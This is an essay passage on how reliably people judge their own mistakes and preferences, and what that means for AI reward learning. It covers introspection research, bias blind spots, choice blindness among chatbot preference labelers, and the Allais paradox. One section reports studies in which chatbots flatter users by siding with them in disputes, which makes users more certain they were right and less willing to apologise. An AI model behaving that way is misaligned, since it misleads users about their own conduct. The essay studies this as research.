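Interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

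Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe this experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their account, people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, and their answer is right when the real cause is also plausible. Position on a table isn't a plausible reason for liking stockings, so people would cite a quality such as sheerness instead.

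If people answer this way, they should also name plausible causes that had no effect, and they do. In one experiment, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. In another, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, and 86% of those whose version described a messy crib said the description increased the scene's emotional impact. Students who read the scene without the description reported the same impact. In several of these experiments, outsiders who had only read about the set-up made much the same claims as the participants, who therefore seemed to be relying on common knowledge about people rather than introspection.

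A learner listening to Maya would face both kinds of error. People offer "I was tired" as an explanation whether or not it is true, and they almost never mention that the cake was at the right-hand end of the counter, even when that affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they themselves were no better than the participants at predicting which factors would matter. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the factor the experimenters varied may often have been a minor cause, in which case people who named something else were right.

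One experiment shows why this last concession matters. Students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and then named a detergent, among other things. The pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. So about half of the students who gave an intended answer after memorising the pairs would have given it anyway. When one of them says "My mother uses Tide", there is roughly an even chance that the pairs made no difference, in which case the experiment gives no reason to doubt the explanation. The experiment shows that the pairs influenced some students, but not which ones.

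Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the statistical tests were unsuitable. When these critics reanalysed an experiment in which women assessed a job applicant, they found clear evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) pose a more recent challenge, based on individuals' choices, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 people for each of three experiments. In two, participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, participants chose between films, and at the end had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

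Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or looking only at which option was better on an attribute and not by how much. The researchers estimated the weights and shortcuts each person had actually used by fitting models of choice to that person's 100 decisions.

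Morris and colleagues correlated each participant's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes, and 0.57 in the one on films. Around half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants found their shortcuts harder to describe. Between 35% and 47% got the whole method right, compared with 17% by chance. Specialists had expected people to be less accurate about their weights. After reading a description of the experiments on homes, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure.

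Morris and colleagues also tested the claim that outsiders do as well. They showed each new participant all of one earlier participant's choices, and paid them for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers may have had direct access to how they were choosing. Or they may just have known more about themselves, for example that they hate small flats, though participants with more experience of renting or of films were no more accurate.

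Most of these results are compatible with the earlier ones. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real influences are noticeable and plausible, and a table of nine labelled attributes makes the influences as noticeable as possible. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has listed for them. The observers' results are harder to explain with Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because it implies that a chooser should have no advantage over a well-informed stranger.

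A student thesis by Farber (2026) offers some contrary evidence. In it, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods described by nine attributes. Only 12.9% of them ranked first the attribute that had weighed most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random ranking. But 27 choices may be too few to identify which attribute weighs most for a person. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed a large number, so some of the mismatch Farber found may come from errors in the estimates rather than from people's lack of self-knowledge.

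Even perfect reports of this kind would not solve the learner's main problem. The fitted weights come from people's choices, so someone who reports them correctly has described their own policy, which the learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already knows completely. For example, a man who always rents the cheapest flat may care only about rent, or he may care about five other things and ignore them because reading nine lines a hundred times is tedious. The model of the single-attribute shortcut gives one attribute a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, which fits his choices equally well in both cases. Only he could tell a learner which is true. Morris and colleagues did ask their participants which strategy they thought people *should* use for these choices, which is much closer to asking about mistakes, but they have not analysed the answers in this paper.

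### Recognising a bias

Psychologists who ask people directly about their errors usually ask how prone they are to a particular bias. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

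Stanford students may really be less biased than the average American, so a year later Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80. A real difference in bias can't explain the remaining gap, since the students in a class can't on average be less biased than the class average.

The second survey also asked about three weaknesses that people tend to notice: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, but the difference was not statistically significant. When 76 travellers at San Francisco airport filled in a longer survey, they again claimed no advantage on these three. They generally claimed to be less prone than other travellers to biases that people rarely notice in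 themselves, but about equally prone to biases that people eventually notice.

Pronin and colleagues explain the pattern partly by whether an error leaves visible evidence. A paper promised for September and still unfinished in November is hard to overlook, but a person who overrates a colleague's competence because the colleague is good-looking sees only a competent colleague. However, the biases that people rarely notice are also mostly the ones that reflect badly on them, so we can't tell from the survey whether people fail to notice these biases or don't want to know about them.

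Maya's errors are mostly noticeable. She hears the alarm, switches it off, and is still in bed at eight. But even when a group avoids the obvious error of rating itself as better than its peers, its members may still be wrong about which of them procrastinate most, or about which delays were procrastination and which were sensible.

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) used a larger sample to measure how the blind spot varies from person to person. In it, 661 American online workers rated themselves and the average American on 14 biases, using a scale from 1 to 7. Each person's score was how much higher they rated the average American than themselves, averaged across the biases. The mean score was 1.48, and individual scores ranged from −1.50 to 5.14. About 85% of participants scored above zero by at least a marginally significant amount, and only one scored significantly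 below zero.

The scores were also stable. When 83 people from an earlier sample answered the same questions again eight days later, their two scores correlated at 0.80.

If everyone rated their own biases 1.5 points too low, a learner could correct for this by adding 1.5 to every rating, much as Horter and colleagues reversed a judge's systematically wrong verdicts. But no correction will work unless people who rate themselves as more biased really are more biased, and the evidence for that is weak. Scopelliti and colleagues cite tests that found little or no relation between recognising a bias in oneself and committing it. In their own data, 100 people also took a set of decision-making tests. The size of a person's blind spot had a correlation of only 0.14 with their resistance to framing effects (changes of mind caused by rewording a problem), and of 0.06 with how well they judged the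 extent of their own knowledge.

People may fail to recognize a bias even in something they did a minute ago. Pronin and colleagues had 91 Stanford students compare themselves with other students there on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves as better than average. They then read that most people do this, and had to say how the most objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, only 19 (24%) expected a less flattering result, while 63% thought their ratings had been accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

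Some of those who stood by their ratings were surely right. If 45 of the 91 really were better than the typical student, then at least 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves. Only 19 admitted doing so, and the experiment can't show whether those 19 were among the 34. This question matters more to a learner, because an admission is useful only if the people who make it are more likely to have erred than those who don't.

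Pronin and colleagues came closer to an answer with 20 pairs of students who took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that they had scored in the 80th percentile, and the other that they had scored in the 30th. In 15 of the pairs, the student who had supposedly done well thought the test was more valid. Since the scores were arbitrary, they must have influenced these opinions, at least in the group as a whole. Students in those 15 pairs recognised that their own score had some influence on their opinion, but they thought their partner's score had influenced their partner more. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the influence at 3.57 for themselves and 4.30 for their partner.

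### The size of an error

Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment, run by Nisbett, Eugene Borgida and Amos Tversky, that asked students how much a piece of information had influenced them. Sixty students guessed how University of Michigan students had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some first learned how one participant, supposedly chosen at random, had behaved, which could act as an anchor and pull their guesses towards it. In some cases the anchor had a huge effect, and in others it had none or even spread the guesses out a little. The students reported relying on it moderately in every case.

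If people report impulses the way these students reported anchors, Maya would describe her impulse as moderate whether its true strength was 0, 0.5 or 1.5. Her report would be reasonable in each case, but we couldn't use it to tell how strong the impulse was. Impulses may be different, since people can feel an impulse to eat cake, unlike an anchor. Still, it isn't obvious that feeling an impulse is enough to measure it.

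Confidence ratings are more promising, because people can rate their confidence in a single choice without knowing why they made it. Economists use the term "cognitive uncertainty" for a person's doubt about whether a choice is the best one by their own standards. Morris and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's confidence in their choices tracked how good those choices were.

Suppose Maya is 90% sure of some lunches and 60% sure of others, and is right at exactly those rates. The odds in favour of the dish she chose are then 9 to 1 in the first case and 3 to 2 in the second. The logarithms of these odds are about 2.2 and 0.4, so a learner should give the first kind of choice more than five times as much weight as the second. This would let β vary from one judgement to the next, as Horter and colleagues did with a language model, except that the information would come from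 the person who made the choice.

When someone reports low enough confidence in a choice, the choice can be evidence against the option they picked. Suppose a person choosing between cake and fruit takes the cake while saying "there's maybe a one in five chance I'm right about this." They are reporting an impulse, since someone choosing calmly would normally switch if they were less than 50% sure. If the report is accurate, the learner should treat the choice as evidence that the person values fruit more.

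A learner that knows how likely a person is to be wrong may still not know how much the error would matter. If Maya is 95% sure that she rented the better of two flats, but would lose 10 units of reward if she were wrong, her expected loss is 0.5. If she is 60% sure about a dessert and would lose 0.5 by choosing wrongly, her expected loss is 0.2. She is much less sure about the dessert, but a helper should look again at her choice of flat. To work this out, a learner has to know the stakes, which depend on the reward function it is trying to infer.

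Confidence probably also reveals some kinds of error better than others. People feel doubt when two options seem close, so low confidence is a fair sign that they could easily have chosen the other. A bias that makes one option seem clearly better removes that doubt, so confidence is less likely to reveal the error. Nisbett and Wilson found something like this with students who watched an interview with a teacher. Half saw him act warmly, and half saw him act coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, which was the same in both. They insisted that their dislike of him had not affected their judgment of his accent, and that the accent had made them like him less.

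Choice blindness experiments, in which people defend an option they had actually rejected, are a similar reason for caution. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) links confident but false explanations to decisions that had only weak internal support. In the cake example, a confidence rating may help a learner estimate β, which describes random slips, but it will help less with the impulse, which pushes in the same direction every day.

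People who make the most mistakes may also be the worst at judging themselves. This is the Dunning-Kruger effect, which Scopelliti and colleagues mention as one possible explanation of the blind spot. In the usual graph, people in the bottom quarter on a test place themselves far above their real rank, while those in the top quarter place themselves somewhat below it. But the graph would look the same if everyone were equally poor at judging themselves. Suppose everyone guesses they are at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, with an average rank of 12.5, will overestimate themselves by an average of 47.5 points, and the top quarter, with an average rank of 87.5, will underestimate themselves by an average of 27.5. Everyone in this example has equal insight, so the graph alone can't show that unskilled people have less.

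People differ in how well they know themselves. In the experiments on homes and films, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave participants questionnaires about how self-reflective and insightful they were, along with tests of attention and reasoning, but nothing they measured reliably predicted who would be accurate. A learner therefore can't identify the people whose self-reports are accurate by asking them whether they know themselves well.

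### No answer key for what people want

To measure how well people judge their errors, an experimenter needs to know what the errors were. The experimenters above identified errors in different ways. The stockings were identical, the scores on the social intelligence test were arbitrary, and the members of a class can't all be less biased than the class average. Morris and colleagues compared people's reports with a model of their choices. None of the experimenters knew what a participant really wanted and compared the participant's choice with that.

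Lee and Hare (2023), in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, suggest that decisions without universal objective values are perhaps the most common kind, and that people making them have only subjective values to go on.

The interviewers asked about the stockings' quality, and identical stockings don't differ in quality, so this case isn't an exception even though shoppers have preferences about stockings. If the interviewers had asked people to choose a pair to keep, calling the preference for the right-hand side an error would have required assuming that nobody wants stockings because of where they lie on a table. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, but it is still normative, like the view that anchoring is a bias.

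Researchers can make some progress by checking whether a person's choices are consistent. If Maya chooses whichever of cake and fruit is on the right, at least some of her choices don't reflect a stable taste for either dish. But a person may also make the same mistake every time, as Maya may have done on her five weekday mornings.

A learner could instead test Maya on questions that have an answer key and assume that the result carries over. Suppose she answers a few hundred factual questions and is right about 90% of the time when she says she is 90% sure. The learner could then treat her as 90% likely to be right when she says she is 90% sure about lunch. This assumption has some basis, because she reports her doubt on the same scale in both cases and the results on homes and films show that people can report accurately on choices that depend on their tastes, but nothing she does at lunch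 could test it.

Another reason to doubt that people know their own errors well is that they seem to know most about errors that get clear feedback, such as a wrong answer on a test or a missed deadline. But someone who spends thirty years in the wrong career may never find out what another would have been like. Even when the consequences of a choice are known, the person still has to judge whether they are bad, which is another self-assessment that nobody can check.

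Some errors fall in between. When Maya sets her alarm so that she can run and then doesn't run, both the plan and the failure are on record. If she says "I meant to run and I didn't", a learner can check that she planned to run and didn't, but not that she really wanted to. Procrastination and the planning fallacy are errors of this kind, and they are also the ones people didn't claim to be less prone to than others.

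So a learner would have reason to trust Maya about which attributes mattered in a choice when those attributes were plain to see, provided it treats her report as describing her choices and not her goals. It could give some weight to her saying that a particular choice went against her plan, especially once the consequences are visible. It could also use her confidence to estimate roughly which choices were close. It should give very little weight to general claims such as "I'm less biased than most people", and not much more to her estimate of how strong an impulse was.

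A learner may be able to measure the strength of an impulse without asking the person to rate it. Maya could go through the 73 lunches out of 100 at which she had cake and say, yes or no, whether she would have had fruit without the impulse. The learner could then count her answers to work out the strength of the impulse, which she couldn't report herself.

However, the method is sensitive to her mistakes about which lunches were lapses. Suppose that only 11 of the 73 lunches were real lapses, so she prefers cake, but she judges each lunch correctly only 75% of the time. She will identify about 8 of the 11 real lapses, but will also mislabel as lapses about 16 of the 62 lunches when she wanted cake. The learner subtracts 24 from 73, gets 49, and infers that she slightly prefers fruit. Given her 75% accuracy, it could correct the count and recover the 11. But to measure that accuracy, someone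 would need to know which lunches really were lapses.

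## How easily can a person's view of their own rationality be changed?

Even if someone managed to measure how often Maya judges her own lapses correctly, the figure would be of little use if her judgements depended on where she grew up, what the learner had just asked her, or whom she had been talking to.

### Culture, occasion and influence

In the cake example with β = 1, a reported impulse of 0.5 implies a preference for cake, and 1.5 implies a preference for fruit. Two people with identical tastes and habits could easily give these two answers if one grew up among people who treat dessert at lunch as a failure of self-control and the other among people who treat it as the normal end of a meal. A learner that accepts both answers will keep serving one of them the wrong dish, and asking again won't help because each person gives the same answer every time. If the learner averages the answers,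 the impulse is 1 and the inferred gap is zero, so both people appear not to care which they eat. To correct for upbringing, the learner would need another normative assumption about which culture's view of dessert is right.

Variation within one person is easier to spot. Suppose Maya calls eating cake that day a lapse 70% of the time when the learner asks in the evening, and 30% of the time when it asks straight after lunch. If she has a settled view and her mood only adds noise to her answers, the learner can ask at many different times and take the average. If she has no settled view, an average of 50% only reflects how the learner spread its questions over the day.

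Someone who wants a particular answer can choose when to ask. A company that sells fruit would ask every evening, and after a thousand evenings it would have the 70% it wanted, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. More data would only make the learner more confident in the answer that suits the company, which may also run the learner.

### Two questions about reporters

In a 1950 survey of Americans, 36% of one group agreed that "communist" journalists should be free to report from the United States, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. Another group answered the questions in reverse order, and 90% agreed about the American journalists and 73% about the communist ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37 in every 100 people would have answered the question about communists differently in the other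 order.

The blog post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* recounts these figures and suggests that most respondents had both a mild attachment to press freedom and a mild nationalism, and that the first question brought one of the two to mind. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which answer was the real one, and the post calls such values "underdetermined". If some of Maya's verdicts on her own lunches are underdetermined too, a learner can't treat her changing answers as noise around a true value, because there was no true value before it asked.

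The respondents were giving opinions about journalists, though, not rating their own rationality. Whether the result carries over depends on the kind of self-assessment. The post suggests that people are most changeable on matters they have thought about least, and few people have thought much about how strong their impulses are. General ratings ("how disciplined are you?") and estimates of an impulse should therefore be quite sensitive to the questions around them. Maya's judgment of a particular morning should be less sensitive, since she remembers the morning and knows she had planned to run. Even so, a learner that first asks "Did you set the alarm so that you could run?" will probably get the answer "it was a mistake" more often than one that first asks how badly she slept.

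The bias blind spot looked stable over eight days, but Scopelliti and colleagues asked the same questions both times, so we can infer little about how different surrounding questions would have affected it.

The post also raises the old puzzle of whether what people do when drunk reveals their true values. It answers "do you want it to?" and adds that the person deciding will probably be sober. Maya has the same problem when sober, since at nine she regrets what seemed right at 6.30. Most people would side with her judgment at nine, though she makes it after she has already had the sleep.

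One commenter mentions a legend that the ancient Sumerians reconsidered their sober decisions while drunk and their drunken decisions while sober, and acted only if they agreed both times. A learner could apply the same rule and count a choice as a mistake only if Maya calls it one at both hours. It would rarely mislabel a sound choice as a mistake, but it would miss nearly all her morning lapses, because at 6.30 she never thinks she is having one.

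### Defending a choice one never made

Question order works by bringing different considerations to mind. Choice blindness experiments use a cruder method, giving people false information about what they chose. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) had people choose between faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and asked for reasons. People noticed at the time in only 13% of cases, and otherwise gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In 2012 Lars Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did something similar with a survey that altered people's answers to moral questions. People noticed a third to a half of the changes, but many defended the opposite of what they had said. These rates come from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which applied the method to people doing the kind of work that trains chatbots.

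Wu showed 50 online workers 20 pairs of chatbot answers each and asked them to pick the better answer in each pair. For half of the pairs, the workers then explained their choice on a separate page. This page normally displayed only the answer they had picked, but four times per person it displayed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". One worker had preferred an account of how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. The page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

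| What the worker wrote after a swap | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu reports that 91% of swaps went unnoticed, which is close to the result for faces, but this figure overstates how little workers knew about their own choices. In about a third of the cases, the workers' reasons fit their original choice, so they seem to have remembered it. In 21%, they clearly invented reasons for the answer they had rejected. (Language models sorted the explanations, and Wu checked the results by hand.) Nine workers never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it and thought it wasn't their business to complain. Wu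 replies that this makes no difference to a company that collects only the labels. It does matter for a learner that must infer what people can report, because an easy way to object would help only the workers who noticed and kept quiet, and the others would need a different remedy.

The task was also fairly easy to do carelessly. Workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely above chance, so many of the pairs may have been close to ties. They also couldn't see the two answers side by side while they wrote. The higher detection rate for moral opinions suggests that people notice more when they already have a view.

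Still, 42 invented explanations are enough to be a problem. An explanation is supposed to report what led to a choice, but the workers never made these choices, so they must have built their explanations from whatever was on the page. Wu found that explanations after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a learner can't pick them out by how fluent they are. People's explanations of their real choices may still be accurate, but their confidence is weak evidence of that.

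People are probably more aware of how they decide than these experiments suggest. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 studies, concludes that people are rarely completely unaware of how they reach decisions, though their understanding is often incomplete or wrong.

Wu's experiment suggests that people are poor at catching errors in a record of their own behaviour. It doesn't show that training labels are wrong, since the workers' original choices were still on file. If a learner's log wrongly records that Maya had cake on Thursday, and Maya is asked whether that was a lapse, she may well explain why she gave in. She may then come to believe her explanation. Wu cites follow-up studies in which people went on to prefer the faces they had been tricked into defending, and in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions.

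### Changes that people don't notice

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found that people are bad at recognising when their own beliefs have changed, so asking someone whether they used to see things differently is an unreliable way to detect a shift in their judgement.

The researchers asked students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and invited only those with firm views (1 to 3, or 7 to 9) to take part. Six to eleven weeks later, depending on the experiment, the students read a one-sided account of the research, nearly 2,000 words long. Half read a text that supported their view, and half read one that opposed it. They then gave their current view and, on a separate sheet, tried to circle the number they had circled at the start of the semester.

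In the averages below, Wolfe and Williams flipped the scale for students who believed in spanking, so 1 means complete conviction on either side and 5 means unsure.

| | Before | After reading | Remembered "before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

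Students who read an opposing text moved a long way towards the middle, but remembered starting most of the way there. Some of this drift would have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked people with firm answers, and a few of them would have answered less firmly on any other day. This is presumably why even the students who read a supporting text drifted a little. Subtracting that drift leaves a change of about 1.4 points in each experiment and a memory error of about 0.9 points, so the students did not remember roughly two thirds of the change.

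Wolfe and Williams offer two explanations. The new view may come to mind more easily than the old one, or people may assume their opinions are stable and infer their past opinion from their present one. They also describe a much older experiment on high-school students' attitudes to bussing for racial integration, in which the experimenters planted a persuasive speaker in each discussion group. The students moved towards the speaker's position and remembered their earlier attitudes as closer to their new ones than they had been.

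None of these people were judging their own rationality, but it seems reasonable to extend the findings to such judgements, at least on the second explanation, because people tend to think of traits such as self-discipline as lasting. If Maya comes to believe that she is hopeless in the mornings, she may also come to believe that she always thought so. A learner should therefore record and date her judgements, and should not rely on her to say how much they have changed or why.

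### Conversations with a flattering chatbot

People now discuss many of their decisions with chatbots, which tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

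Cheng and colleagues then measured how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute of this kind, followed by an AI reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum, and imagined themselves in that person's place. In another, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be flattering or not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the flattering replies raised people's sense of having been in the right by about 2 points in the imagined disputes and 1 point in the real ones. They lowered people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things by 1.45 and 0.49 points, respectively.

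This is about as close as the experiments come to self-assessed rationality, since the participants were judging their own conduct. Being in the right in a quarrel isn't the same as acting in line with one's own goals, but it would help a reward learner to be able to rely on statements like "I did nothing wrong." A full point is a large shift after one short conversation.

It is harder to say whether the flattered participants judged themselves less accurately. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the right. Both groups also talked to a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the non-flattering chatbot making people more self-critical than they would have been alone. The imagined disputes did have a verdict from the forum, but Cheng and colleagues say that their benchmark of human advice, taken from Reddit and newspaper columnists, probably reflects American norms.

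The result has held up in a further experiment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version that *Science* published, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, neither giving the reply a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that it came from an AI made a difference. Warning people that the AI agrees with everybody might work better than telling them that the reply comes from an AI.

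People don't seem to supply that warning themselves. Participants in the 2025 experiments rated the flattering replies as 9% better in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were keener to use it again. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people considered flattering chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Brief conversations with the flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the disagreeable ones did the reverse. Flattery also made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Pronin and colleagues collected the same kind of rating, so if a learner asks Maya how she compares with other people, her answer may depend on which chatbot she used that morning.

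In one large experiment, by contrast, flattering AI advice moved people's choices *away* from their initial leanings on average. According to the study's abstract, reproduced on the website Human Progress, 1,500 participants took AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The advice was measurably flattering and leaned towards whatever the participants already favoured, and most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected the result. One possible explanation is that people already know the reasons for what they are inclined to do, so even a few reasons on the other side are new to them. In a quarrel, people may be less open to such reasons, or the chatbot may offer fewer of them, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Flattering advice can evidently make people more certain that they behaved well and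 still, in other settings, make their choices less one-sided.

### Judging work done with ChatGPT

A chatbot can affect people's self-assessment without flattering them, because it helps with the task. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they solved 13.0 and believed they had solved 16.5.

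Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment found that people were about as overconfident without ChatGPT as with it, although they present their findings as a case of AI making people overconfident. The experiment had 452 participants, who were promised a reward for accurate estimates. Those with ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems and thought they had solved 17.1, while those working alone solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups overestimated themselves by just under four problems. ChatGPT raised actual scores by 3.6 and estimated scores by 3.5, so as a group people knew quite well how much it had helped.

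People were judging something different, though. In the first experiment, 145 of the 246 participants said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. Someone who works like this and estimates their own score is mostly estimating ChatGPT's. Participants thought ChatGPT alone would solve 17.7 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65, so much of their apparent error about themselves may be an error about ChatGPT. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlation 0.21).

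Participants' confidence in a single answer was also a weak guide to whether it was right. It averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. If you took one right and one wrong answer from the same person, they would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, where 50% would be chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was at or below chance. If Maya's confidence were this weakly related to her accuracy, a learner would gain little by using it to set β for each choice.

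*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a newer experiment with a different design, found no sign that AI use distorts self-assessment. In it, 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and those who had used it by 0.53. The differences between the conditions were not statistically significant. Confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well with AI (70%) and without it (75%). So it is fairly well established that people misjudge their performance when they use AI, but not that AI use causes the error. There is much stronger evidence that agreement from a chatbot shifts people's views of themselves.

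### When changing one's mind is a good sign

A defender of self-assessment can reply that people *should* change their judgements when they meet a good reason. If Maya reads that she sleeps far less than she needs and stops calling her mornings in bed a mistake, she has learned something. A judgement that no evidence could change would be a worse guide to her goals, and a learner that kept using her first answer would be relying on a judgement she made without this information.

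The reply is right, and it fits some of the evidence for instability. Rathje and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made attitudes more extreme by presenting facts one-sidedly, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. The students in the spanking experiments changed their minds after reading a long account of research, which is a reasonable response. But swapping a photograph gives people no reason to like the other face.

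An experimenter can separate the two by running the influence in both directions, since someone who follows good reasons should reach the same view either way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot is likely to agree whether the user asks if films are getting longer or shorter. If Maya is 50% sure that staying in bed was a mistake, she might suggest this to a friend who agrees nine times in ten when she is right and one time in ten when she is wrong. If the friend agrees, she should become 90% sure. If a chatbot agrees nine times in ten whatever she says, its agreement should leave her at 50%. If she treats its agreement like the friend's, she ends up 90% sure that it was a mistake or 90% sure that it wasn't, depending on which she suggested.

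The same idea applies to the survey about reporters, where people may have had a good reason for their answers. A person who has just claimed a right for American journalists can see that fairness extends it to the others. But fairness is an equally good reason whichever question comes first. One could test this by letting everyone revise both answers after hearing both questions. If the two groups then agreed, they had not finished thinking it through when they first answered. If they still differed by 37 points, the order of the questions alone would be determining their answers.

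Another check is to tell people what changed their minds. Maya should keep her new view of her mornings when she is told where she read about sleep, if the source was sound. She should become less sure of her view of a quarrel when she learns that the chatbot tells everyone they were right. The experimenter needs a record of her earlier view, because she probably won't remember it.

A person who passes such checks can still be manipulated. In the spanking experiments, the texts for and against both persuaded students, and a student's final view depended on which text the researchers had provided. Careful reading may not have been what moved them, since the students who remembered more of the text changed their minds no more than the others. Even perfect reasoning might not have protected them. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in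 which a flattering AI's agreement can drive an ideally rational person into increasingly confident false beliefs. A learner therefore has to consider who selected the reasons Maya heard, as well as how she reasons. In the spanking case, the natural remedy would be to give every student both texts, with half the students reading them in each order, and see whether they end up agreeing.

These checks work better for groups than for individuals. Once Maya has heard one version of a question, or read one side of an argument, researchers can't find out what she would have said if she had started with the other. They can randomly split a thousand people between the two and measure how much answers to that kind of question change on average. A learner would have to apply that average to Maya, even though she might have given the same answer either way.

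## Does calling one's own choice a mistake settle what one wants?

A learner may hear someone's careful, untampered judgement of their own choice and still not know what they want. People can call a choice a mistake without saying which choice would have been right, or call it irrational and still intend to make it again. Economists have argued for decades about a pair of gambles that illustrates this.

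### Savage's error

Suppose you can choose between two gambles:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

Then you can choose between two more:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people take A and D. To see what is odd about this, imagine that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides each gamble:

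| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble you take. If you cover up that column, A looks the same as C, and B the same as D. Under the sure-thing principle, results common to both options shouldn't affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. This principle is an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

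The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices of this kind. In May 1952, over lunch at a symposium in Paris, he put two of them to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was there to present a theory that included the sure-thing principle. Savage's answers violated that principle. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examine his later view of those answers in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Savage wrote that he had found another way of looking at the gambles, had come to prefer the one that corresponds to C, and had thereby "corrected an error". He also wrote that he still felt an intuitive attraction to his first answers.

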